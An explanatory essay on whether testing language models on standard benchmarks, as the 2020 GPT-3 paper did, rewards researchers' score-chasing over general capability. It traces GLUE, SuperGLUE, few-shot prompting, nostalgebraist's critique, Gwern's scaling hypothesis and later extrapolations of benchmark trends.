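# Does testing language models on standard benchmarks, as the GPT-3 paper did, reward score-chasing over general capability?

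## How GPT-3 was tested in 2020

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI, an American AI company, presented in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it mainly through its scores on dozens of standard tests of language ability. Those scores started an argument that researchers are still having in 2026 about whether such tests show what a model can do in general or mostly reward developers for raising scores.

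### Models, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, average about 0.7 of a word in GPT-3. The model's behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

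Loss measures how badly a model makes these predictions on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, and the loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.3.

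Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. It depends on the model's size and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes, so a bigger model does not always need more compute to train. Brown and colleagues estimated that a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much training compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller, because they trained GPT-3 on far fewer tokens than was typical.

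Loss is precise, but it does not show whether a model can translate a sentence or answer a question about a news story. To test such abilities, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The overview *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* traces the word to surveyors, who cut marks into stone as reference points for their measurements. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark.

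Hill-climbing means making repeated changes to a system and keeping the ones that raise a chosen score. Most engineering works this way, and the method is legitimate, but it becomes a problem when the score rises without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In the two years before GPT-3, the main scoreboard in natural language processing (building software to handle human language) was GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) complained in *GLUE* that most language systems could do only the one task they were designed for, and combined nine existing English tasks into one test. Systems had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive and, in several tasks, whether one sentence followed from another. Some tasks came with hundreds of thousands of training examples,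 and one had only 634. Doing well on the small tasks was meant to require knowledge that a system could use across tasks. Developers uploaded their system's answers to a website, which averaged the task scores and ranked the systems by the result.

Scores on GLUE rose quickly. An early system built on ELMo, a 2018 method for representing words in context, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1, which came from people without special training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) credited these gains to larger models, more compute and more data as well as to new methods, but did not conclude that machines now understood English. GLUE also had a small diagnostic set of hand-built sentence pairs that tested things like negation and quantifiers, scored so that 0 was guessing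 and 1 was perfect. People averaged 0.80 on it, while the best systems averaged only 0.42. So a system could beat the human average on the leaderboard and still fail on parts of English that GLUE was supposed to cover.

Because systems had so little room left to improve on GLUE, the same group built a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. It has eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. The group chose the rest from about 30 proposals, looking for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but systems at the time could not. In COPA, a system reads a statement such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses which of two alternatives was the cause. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. When SuperGLUE launched, a fine-tuned BERT averaged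 69.0, compared with an estimated 89.8 for people.

The SuperGLUE group wanted a measure that would be hard to game, so it limited developers to two submissions a day and six a month to stop them from tuning a system against the hidden answers by trial and error. However, the rules allowed any type of method and ranked systems only by average score, regardless of model size or compute. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a later critique, said that the field had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general marker of its progress.

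### The design of the GPT-3 tests

Nearly all the top systems on these leaderboards relied on fine-tuning. Developers took a model that had learned from general text and trained its weights further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labeled examples of a particular task, usually making a separate copy of the model for each task. Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for avoiding this. Labeled examples are expensive to collect for every new task. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it, so its benchmark score may exaggerate how well it does the underlying task. And people can learn most language tasks from an instruction or a couple of demonstrations, rather than thousands of examples.

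They therefore tested GPT-3 without changing its weights at all. Everything the model learned about a task had to come from the text in front of it, the prompt. The paper covers three versions of this:

- A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, for example "Give the capital of each country. Kenya:".
- A one-shot prompt adds a single solved example, such as "France: Paris", before the question.
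- A few-shot prompt adds as many solved examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100. It might run "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru: Lima. Kenya:", and a model that has caught on continues with "Nairobi".

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. Its design was close to GPT-2's, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, along with books and Wikipedia. The researchers also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and tested all eight. Each time compute was multiplied by a given amount, loss fell by a roughly constant proportion. The researchers acknowledged that this might only mean the models were getting better at predicting trivial details of the training text. They used the benchmarks to check whether lower loss also brought better scores on many unrelated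 tasks, which would mean the models were gaining something more useful.

The tests covered predicting the last word of a passage, choosing the ending of a story, answering trivia questions from memory, translating, working out what a pronoun refers to, common-sense and science questions, and reading comprehension. They also included all of SuperGLUE and some tasks that the researchers invented. For each established benchmark, the researchers compared GPT-3's score with the best published result, which in most cases came from a fine-tuned system. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work, so the paper does not directly measure how much relying on prompts alone lowered its scores.

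Turning a text predictor into a test-taker required some choices. On multiple-choice questions GPT-3 did not write an answer. The researchers computed how probable the model found each option as a continuation of the prompt, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. On three benchmarks they used a different formula,

P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"),

which corrects for options that are likely phrases whatever the question. They adopted it there because it raised scores on the development set, a portion of the data that benchmark makers set aside for tuning. Where a benchmark had such a set, they also tried several numbers of examples per prompt and kept the best. This is hill-climbing on a small scale. It is ordinary practice and much lighter than fine-tuning, but even a model with frozen weights arrived at the test with some benchmark-specific adjustment.

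### The scores

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 saw 32 solved examples per task. It averaged 71.8, a little above a fine-tuned BERT-Large and far below the best fine-tuned system. That system had come within a point of the estimated human score about a year after the benchmark's release.

| SuperGLUE task | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples in prompt | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause or effect) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
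| ReCoRD (missing name in a news story) | 71.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 24.1 | 30.5 | 62.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| CB (is the writer committed to a claim) | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning) | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
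| **Average** | **69.0** | **71.8** | **89.0** |

*Accuracy in percent. The average also takes in a second measure that SuperGLUE uses for three of the tasks.*

GPT-3 and BERT-Large each had an advantage in this comparison. BERT-Large was trained on about 125,000 labeled SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 was given 256 in all, but GPT-3 was some 500 times larger. The result is impressive for how little task data GPT-3 needed, though it may not impress a reader who cares more about what a system costs to build and run.

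GPT-3's scores also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On COPA, it came within three points of the best fine-tuned system. On WiC it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues tried several rewordings of the prompt without fixing this. They noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences. It was also weak at reading comprehension. On RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese schoolchildren, it answered 46.8% of the high-school questions correctly, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model.

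GPT-3 led on some benchmarks, most clearly on LAMBADA, where the model reads a passage and has to supply its last word. The previous best score was 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The examples helped partly because their fill-in-the-blank format showed that the answer must be exactly one word and end the sentence. Without that cue, a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. With only one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none. Some LAMBADA passages had also appeared in the training data, though the researchers' check suggested that this made little difference. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% without looking anything up, ahead of a fine-tuned system that could look up passages in Wikipedia and scored 68.0%.

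The researchers also added their own tests, which were less likely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about 9% of five-digit ones. When given the definition of an invented word, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote a plausible sentence using the word, but the paper shows only a handful of examples and gives no score. People asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

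On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, and the benefit of including examples in the prompt often grew too. One graph combines the scores on 42 benchmarks, with separate lines for zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. The few-shot line climbs faster with model size than the zero-shot line. The graph sums up Brown and colleagues' case, though they cautioned that it was not a rigorous benchmark in itself.

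### A standard way to report base models

This style of testing is now the usual way to report on base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes few-shot prompting as a common way to evaluate such models, citing the GPT-3 paper. A typical recent example is *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its main table for the base model lists 20 benchmarks and gives the number of solved examples in the prompt for each: none for HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a story or a set of instructions), one for DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic), eight for a set of school math problems and 25 for a test of factual recall. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares base models on 50 benchmarks.

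DeepSeek's model was tested on some of the benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 34.3 on DROP and DeepSeek's model scored 87.9. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 78.9 on HellaSwag and DeepSeek's model scored 87.2. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2 and the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the previous generation, scored 85.6. These gaps are approximate because the two developers ran the tests differently.

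The dispute began within days of the GPT-3 paper, when the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2 and complained that OpenAI had written the paper for a research community fixated on benchmarks. Defenders answered that one model's gains across many tasks, without training for any of them, were the evidence of general ability that mattered. The writer Gwern considered GPT-3 a major advance, but Gwern's essay *scaling hypothesis* (2020) still advised readers to look at samples of the model's writing because the benchmark graphs left out much of what it could do.

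## The case that the GPT-3 paper chased benchmark scores

nostalgebraist set out the complaint in the blog post "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The disappointment was with the paper, not the model. In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's researchers to people who find a superintelligent alien and report only that it has an IQ of about 100 when it takes the test blackout drunk, during eight simultaneous games of chess.

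Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that disappointment with GPT-3 was the consensus at the time, and that people scoffed at training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains in score. nostalgebraist also found the gains modest, but mainly objected that OpenAI's researchers had treated scores as the thing worth reporting.

### GPT-2 as the better example

nostalgebraist thought GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, mattered because it was a very good language model with a broad grasp of language, and that its benchmark scores were just an entertaining way to show this. For example, OpenAI's researchers got it to summarize an article by adding "TL;DR" at the end and taking what it wrote next as the summary. Nobody would want to produce summaries this way, and the results were far from the best available, but they were striking because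 nobody had prepared GPT-2 for the task. nostalgebraist compared this to an artist showing off by painting with the wrong hand.

By contrast, nostalgebraist thought the GPT-3 researchers cared almost entirely about how high the scores were. The post compares them to someone who boasts that a ten-year-old math prodigy can get a perfect SAT math score in under ten minutes, but admits she hasn't proved any new theorems.

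This contrast between the two papers is overdrawn. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues said they wanted "competent generalists" rather than narrow experts, but they also relied heavily on scores. The abstract reports record results on seven of eight language-modeling datasets, and says GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, without using any of its 127,000 training examples. They also made adjustments for particular benchmarks. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-2 first scored 52.66%, below the previous record of 59.23%. The researchers then added a filter to rule out very common words, which rarely end a sentence, and the score rose to 63.24%.

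### Goodhart's law

nostalgebraist wrote that the attention to benchmark scores "starts to feel like Goodhart's Law". The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people begin to aim at a number that they had been using as a gauge. Suppose that exam marks are a good guide to how much history a school's pupils know. If the school starts paying teachers according to those marks, teachers will drill the likeliest questions, marks will rise faster than knowledge, and the marks will become a worse guide. The same can happen with a language benchmark. Once a high place on a leaderboard brings publications and prestige, developers have a reason to make any change that raises the score, even if it helps with nothing else.

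The post does not explain how Goodhart's law applies to GPT-3, and the law in its usual form fits badly. It predicts that scores will make a system look better than it is, whereas nostalgebraist believed that GPT-3's scores made it look worse, because prompting hides ability. The post's argument is really about researchers' attention. nostalgebraist claimed that people in natural language processing "had to" find the results interesting because they judged their own work by these numbers. A benchmark can distort a field's priorities in this way even if nobody has inflated the scores.

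### The comparison with BERT-Large

In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist observed only that GPT-3 did not do especially well on SuperGLUE. The 2021 essay makes a sharper argument, that on most tasks GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller. If so, the abilities these tests require already existed in a small model from 2018. Either GPT-3 could do much more than its scores showed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. nostalgebraist thought the answer mattered a great deal and that no amount of prompting could settle it.

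The comparison holds for several of the benchmarks. GPT-3 and BERT-Large had similar average scores on SuperGLUE, and Brown and colleagues reported that they were also close on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. GPT-3 beat an early fine-tuned BERT on the reading test DROP, but its score of 36.5 was far below the record of 89.1. However, GPT-3 led BERT-Large by about 20 points on two of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and trailed it by about 20 on another. The paper also covers translation, arithmetic and news writing, but does not compare GPT-3 with BERT on them.

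nostalgebraist acknowledged that GPT-3 had seen fewer solved examples than the fine-tuned models, but added that the gap was often small. That is true of some SuperGLUE tasks, which have only a few hundred training examples, but not of the benchmark as a whole. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large's average, a tiny fraction of what BERT-Large had trained on.

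The difference in size is also hard to interpret, because the two models have different designs. BERT reads the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-3 sees only the words that came before. In a reply to a commenter, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-style model needs roughly 100 times as many parameters to compete with a BERT-style one. On that estimate, most of the 500-fold difference only made up for GPT-3's design, and the comparison shows little about the effect of making a GPT-style model bigger.

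In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note about P-tuning to the essay. P-tuning is a method that trains part of the prompt instead of having a person write it. With it, GPT models had become competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. This supports nostalgebraist's view that ordinary prompts understated GPT-3's ability, although the note includes no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

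### Tests that nostalgebraist wanted more of

The test that most impressed nostalgebraist asked GPT-3 to use invented words in sentences. Psychologists give children similar tests because a child can't have memorized a phrase containing a newly invented word. In the best-known version, the wug test, a child sees a picture of a creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and has to give the plural.

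nostalgebraist thought that success on such a task deserved top billing. Instead, the post complains, OpenAI's researchers tried it six times, reported six successes and moved on, though they had used large samples and compared model sizes on around 40 less interesting tasks. In fact there were only five trials, because a person wrote the first of the six sentences as an example. Brown and colleagues ran them in one sitting without retries and judged every sentence at least plausible, including an awkward one in which people "screeghed at each other" (to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it).

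Two years later, *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a benchmark with 496 items, adapted from existing puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one puzzle, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the model has to decide who "they" are. *WinoDict* replaces the key word with an invented one and supplies its definition, so "feared" becomes "plested", and the model is told that to plest means to be scared of something. The table shows the results for the four sizes of GPT-3 on the puzzles from the older of the benchmark's two sources.

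| | Invented words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 50.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 54.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 59.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| People | 91.7 | 96.5 |

*Accuracy in percent, with five solved examples in the prompt for the models and none for people. Guessing gives 50%.*

These results support nostalgebraist's complaint about the missing metric. Curie did well on the ordinary puzzles but was not far above chance with invented words, a weakness not visible in its standard score. The results also show that five plausible sentences were too little evidence to judge the ability, since even the largest GPT-3 was wrong more than a quarter of the time. A model might have been translating each definition back into a familiar word, so Eisenschlos and colleagues also wrote 20 items using meanings that have no single English word, such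 as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. GPT-3 got 68% of these right, so this shortcut probably does not explain its results.

Recent models do well on the basic task. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), GPT-4o correctly interpreted all ten invented expressions that the researchers defined for it, including "to wink at Pringles". In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two smaller models each made no mistakes in 40 cases when sorting invented verbs by their meaning in context. Half the cases were about handing something over and half were about a kind of movement. Harder versions can still be informative. *KoAGE* (2026), which tests models on new Korean words, found that colloquial words were the hardest, and half of those are blends or abbreviations that leave out parts of the original words.

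nostalgebraist also wanted a better test of whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in its prompt. The paper's arithmetic tests used 50 solved problems per prompt, and the post asks what the 50th could teach a model that the 49th had not. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should hardly need examples. If it was working out the rules from the prompt, that would be a remarkable general reasoning ability, and the researchers should have said so. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on made-up kinds of arithmetic, where symbols such as the plus sign have unfamiliar meanings. A model that reasons in general should do about as well on these as on real arithmetic.

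Examples did make a difference, however. GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit addition was 4.0% with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. On a puzzle where it had to remove stray characters from a word, its accuracy rose from about 8% with no examples to 67% with 100. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was learning these letter puzzles from the prompt, because such odd tasks were unlikely to appear in its training text. They plotted accuracy on this puzzle against the number of examples. nostalgebraist missed that graph on first reading and later called it more impressive than the SuperGLUE one, but still did not think the researchers cared much about learning from examples.

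### What nostalgebraist later withdrew

In December 2021, nostalgebraist reviewed the post and still endorsed most of it. In the review, nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI's researchers spent most of the paper reproducing BERT's results and very little of it getting GPT-3 to do things that no earlier model could. Nostalgebraist called matching BERT with a 175-billion-parameter model an "underwhelming punchline" and, if anything, an argument against prompting, and added that the researchers caused confusion by calling GPT-3's use of examples "meta-learning", which suggests that the model learns new tasks on the spot. The researchers had said in a footnote that the term also covered recognizing tasks from training.

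nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that this was about the least interesting paper on such models that one could imagine in 2020, calling it wrong even as hyperbole. OpenAI had made a bigger jump in scale than earlier developers, and it was useful to know what happened, even if the answer was nothing very new. nostalgebraist also regretted complaining that the model didn't deserve the name GPT-3, and having been too confident that large models were fundamentally like small ones.

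Nostalgebraist also withdrew an assumption that is more important to the argument. In 2020, nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use prompting in practice, and that OpenAI's researchers were using it only to explore what the model knew. In the comments, nostalgebraist argued that spending a few days preparing labeled data for fine-tuning would usually give better results. Then OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as a service that customers controlled with written prompts. In the review, nostalgebraist admits that this came as a surprise and that OpenAI had been serious about prompting all along. This makes it less persuasive to say that testing GPT-3 with prompts handicapped it. A prompted score may be a poor guide to the most that GPT-3 could do, but it is a reasonable guide to what a customer with a similar prompt would get.

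### Uninformative scores or the wrong research

In the post, nostalgebraist complains that readers learn little about GPT-3 from its benchmark scores and that such scores draw researchers toward the wrong questions. The post supports the second complaint much better. nostalgebraist cites GPT-3's mediocre SuperGLUE result as a sign that the model was only a small advance, which makes sense only if SuperGLUE scores are informative. The argument about BERT-Large also depends on those scores. At most, nostalgebraist can claim that the scores set a minimum and that GPT-3 could perhaps do much better.

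Some of the best evidence about Brown and colleagues' priorities is their explanation of which results they emphasized. They wrote that tests with one example, or sometimes none, seemed the fairest comparison with people. But they highlighted the results with many examples because many of these were "only slightly behind state-of-the-art fine-tuned models". Eight of the nine groups of results in the GPT-3 paper cover established benchmarks.

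Even so, nostalgebraist exaggerated in saying that the researchers cared almost entirely about benchmarks. For the remaining group of tasks, they wrote 2,000 problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and 10,000 items for each of five letter puzzles. They also collected 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-3 scored 65.2% on these questions, and the average applicant scored 57%.

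The decision not to fine-tune GPT-3 also counts against the charge of score-chasing. Brown and colleagues named strong benchmark performance as fine-tuning's main advantage, and a team that mainly wanted to top leaderboards would have used it. They accepted lower scores because they wanted to show what one model could do without training for each task. Familiar benchmarks suited that purpose, since readers already knew how other systems had done on them. Several commenters on the post went further, arguing that the scores were important news in themselves because they confirmed OpenAI's prediction that a larger GPT-2 would be more generally capable.

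## The case that the scores showed a growing general ability

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, was one of these commenters. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Kokotajlo admitted having half expected some hidden catch to stop models from improving as they grew. Because of the results, Kokotajlo became about 90% confident that scaling up language models would work, up from about 60%, and put the chance of some form of transformative AI within five years at about 30%, up from about 20%.

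nostalgebraist replied that the trend was already familiar, even if nobody had tested it at this size. Since GPT-2, other groups had built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and results had kept improving. But not everyone who followed this work expected the trend to hold. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalled thinking that those same models showed the gains starting to slow, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3's loss instead stayed close to the predicted line. If even an enthusiast had doubts, the confirmation was worth more than nostalgebraist allowed.

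### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, simple neural networks develop more sophisticated abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more varied data, without anyone designing those abilities in. Gwern argued for it by considering what a model has to learn to predict text. Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to appear together, and its loss falls quickly. The remaining errors are harder to fix. To stop predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, for example, a model has to learn something about freezers. Such mistakes are rare, so fixing them hardly changes the average loss, but Gwern thought these last small improvements required most of what people call intelligence.

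In the 2021 essay, nostalgebraist accepted much of this, including that a model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities. The two disagreed about whether an affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter. Gwern thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed that it would. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 cut the loss from GPT-2's 3.3 or so to 1.73, and roughly a thousand times more compute would lower it to about 1.24.

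Those figures mix two units. Gwern calculated GPT-2's loss with base-2 logarithms but took GPT-3's from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's argument, because it means that a fairly small drop in loss brought all of GPT-3's improvements and that the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring another drop of similar size.

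Gwern wrote that GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA and WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, would not lead a reader to expect its jokes or its mostly working JavaScript tutorials. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's. This comparison reflects one reader's taste, and nostalgebraist objected that such a ratio doesn't show how a model fails. GPT-3 failed less often than smaller models but just as badly. For example, it wrote a Harry Potter plot summary in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing.

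### One model for every task

nostalgebraist later conceded in the comments that comparing GPT-3 with fine-tuned systems was not like for like, partly because a single GPT-3 took every test.

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, argued that a single model would show impressive general ability if it matched people on nearly all of the GPT-3 benchmarks with at most 100 examples of each. A fine-tuned model that matched people on one benchmark would have impressed Finnveden much less, because models often succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in a dataset. The single model would have little chance to learn each benchmark's quirks from so few examples, and it could probably do many other tasks, including some with economic value. GPT-3 fell well short of that standard, so the argument supports OpenAI's way of testing more than the scores themselves.

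### Flat lines, noise or sudden jumps

An appendix to the GPT-3 paper plots the score on each benchmark against model size, and nostalgebraist thought these graphs made the smooth average less convincing. On WiC, MultiRC and most of the reading comprehension tests, nostalgebraist saw curves that had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, and the gap to fine-tuned systems looked unlikely to close. Other curves were so noisy that the benefit of size could be large or close to zero. nostalgebraist found the trends more encouraging on COPA, many of the translation tests and tasks where the model completes a passage.

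A commenter, dxu, replied that a flat curve can mean the model's design is unsuited to the task, in which case extra parameters will never help much. But it can also mean the model is still too small, and its score will rise suddenly at some larger size. dxu listed eight tasks on which scores had apparently risen this way.

| Task | dxu's reading | nostalgebraist's reading |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters, then a jump at 175 billion | Too noisy to tell |
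| CB | Noise up to 13 billion, then a jump at 175 billion | Too noisy to tell |
| WSC | Noise up to 2.6 billion, then steady gains | Too noisy to tell |
| RTE | Noise up to 2.6 billion, then steady gains | No specific comment |
| ANLI, round 3 (does a statement follow from a passage) | Noise up to 13 billion, then a jump at 175 billion | Mostly flat |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | A jump at 1.3 billion, then steady gains | Like the other reading tests, but noisier |
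| Arithmetic | Mostly flat up to 6.7 billion, then rapid gains | Appears only at very large sizes, and noisily |
| Removing stray characters from a word | Faster gains after 6.7 billion | Encouraging |

nostalgebraist at first thought dxu had a fair point, but went back to the graphs and decided that the jumps looked like noise. The answer depends partly on how many questions each test has. The development set for CB has only 57 items, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score anywhere from 58% to 82% by luck, and its curve can't settle the argument. BoolQ's development set has more than 3,000 items, so luck would rarely move a score by more than two points, and noise is a poor explanation for a clear jump there.

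However, the spacing of the models exaggerates some of the jumps. The largest GPT-3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, which is only about twice the size of the one below. Even a steady trend would therefore show its biggest rise between the last two models, which weakens the evidence from the three tasks where dxu saw a jump at 175 billion parameters.

On arithmetic, both sides agreed that the ability appeared late. Gwern blamed the way GPT-3's text is split into tokens, which keeps the model from seeing individual digits. One four-digit number might be a single token while the next is two uneven pieces, and the model has to work out which digits each piece stands for before it can add them. Gwern noted that writing numbers with commas markedly improved GPT-3's five-digit addition, and thought that tokens also explained much of its trouble with letter puzzles. He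 predicted that models given separate digits would improve more smoothly and could match GPT-3 at much smaller sizes. If so, the jump shows when the model learned which digits the tokens stood for, and its skill at arithmetic may have grown more gradually. This explanation would not cover BoolQ or ANLI, which mostly don't depend on spelling or digits.

In 2021, nostalgebraist gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to improve gradually at nearly everything. Because loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore pushes a model to become passable at its worst subjects before it perfects its best ones, and nostalgebraist thought this made sudden leaps unlikely.

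A commenter called janus pointed out that gradual gains on each token can still cause a sudden jump on a whole task. Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens and a single bad one ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.003% of the time (0.9^100). At 99% per token its success rate is 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument and thought it might explain the arithmetic results. It doesn't apply in the same way to multiple-choice tests, where the model only ranks the options.

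### Projecting the scores of larger models

Finnveden tried to work out how GPT-3's successors would score by extending the trends in the GPT-3 paper. The first step was to put the benchmarks on a common scale, since 60% is a poor score on a yes/no test but may be a good one when there are no options to choose from. Finnveden used this formula:

normalised score = (score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

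If random guessing gives 50% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a model that scores 72.5% is halfway up the scale. Finnveden often guessed the maximum, and usually set it about 5% above the human score where one was available.

Finnveden then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's summary graph had averaged the individual benchmarks, ten of which were arithmetic tests. When the categories were weighted equally, the average rose much less sharply at the largest model size. So some of the acceleration in OpenAI's graph came from the number of arithmetic tests the researchers chose to include.

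Finally, Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss, on a logarithmic scale, instead of its size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed for efficient training but barely enough for the largest. Plotting against size would therefore understate the benefit of building bigger models and training each on a suitable amount of data.

Scores in most categories rose in fairly straight lines with similar slopes. Translation, trivia and pronoun puzzles seem to need different skills, so this pattern is good evidence that lower loss brought broad improvement. It is also consistent with a common factor across the benchmarks, though results from eight closely related models can't establish one. Finnveden cautioned that the slopes were similar partly because researchers pick benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models.

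The three clear exceptions were arithmetic, letter puzzles and ANLI. Scores on arithmetic and letter puzzles stayed flat and then climbed steeply, which Finnveden thought was because narrow tasks become easy once a model learns the trick. On ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool language models, even the largest GPT-3 had only just begun to improve.

Finnveden forecast scores by fitting both straight lines and S-curves, which flatten as scores approach the maximum, and used OpenAI's formulas to estimate how much compute each level of loss would require. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. An increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, by Finnveden's estimate, and advances in hardware and software would lower the cost.

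### How later models compared with the projections

In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden checked the S-curves against PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model Google trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, though OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the benchmarks.

| | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the projection | SuperGLUE | ARC (school science questions) |
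| About as projected | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | HellaSwag |
| Below the projection | Completing passages, pronoun puzzles, question answering | WinoGrande, DROP |
| Average | On trend | On trend |

PaLM also improved a lot on ANLI, roughly as an S-curve would predict. PaLM-2 showed much the same pattern. Finnveden had to estimate its training compute from a leak, and given that uncertainty, the model's average score was consistent with the trend.

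These results support the defenders, but the match is less precise than it looks. Google did not publish PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training data. Developers also had two years to improve their methods, so a model that only matched the trend arguably did slightly worse than expected. By 2022, researchers at DeepMind, another Google lab, had found that OpenAI's formulas recommended too little training data for large models. Finnveden switched to DeepMind's formulas for the 2023 update.

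Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more systematic check in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It covered 36 model sizes from 11 model families, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then fitted an S-curve linking loss to benchmark scores. To back-test the curve, they fitted it using only the weaker models and checked how well it predicted the stronger models' scores.

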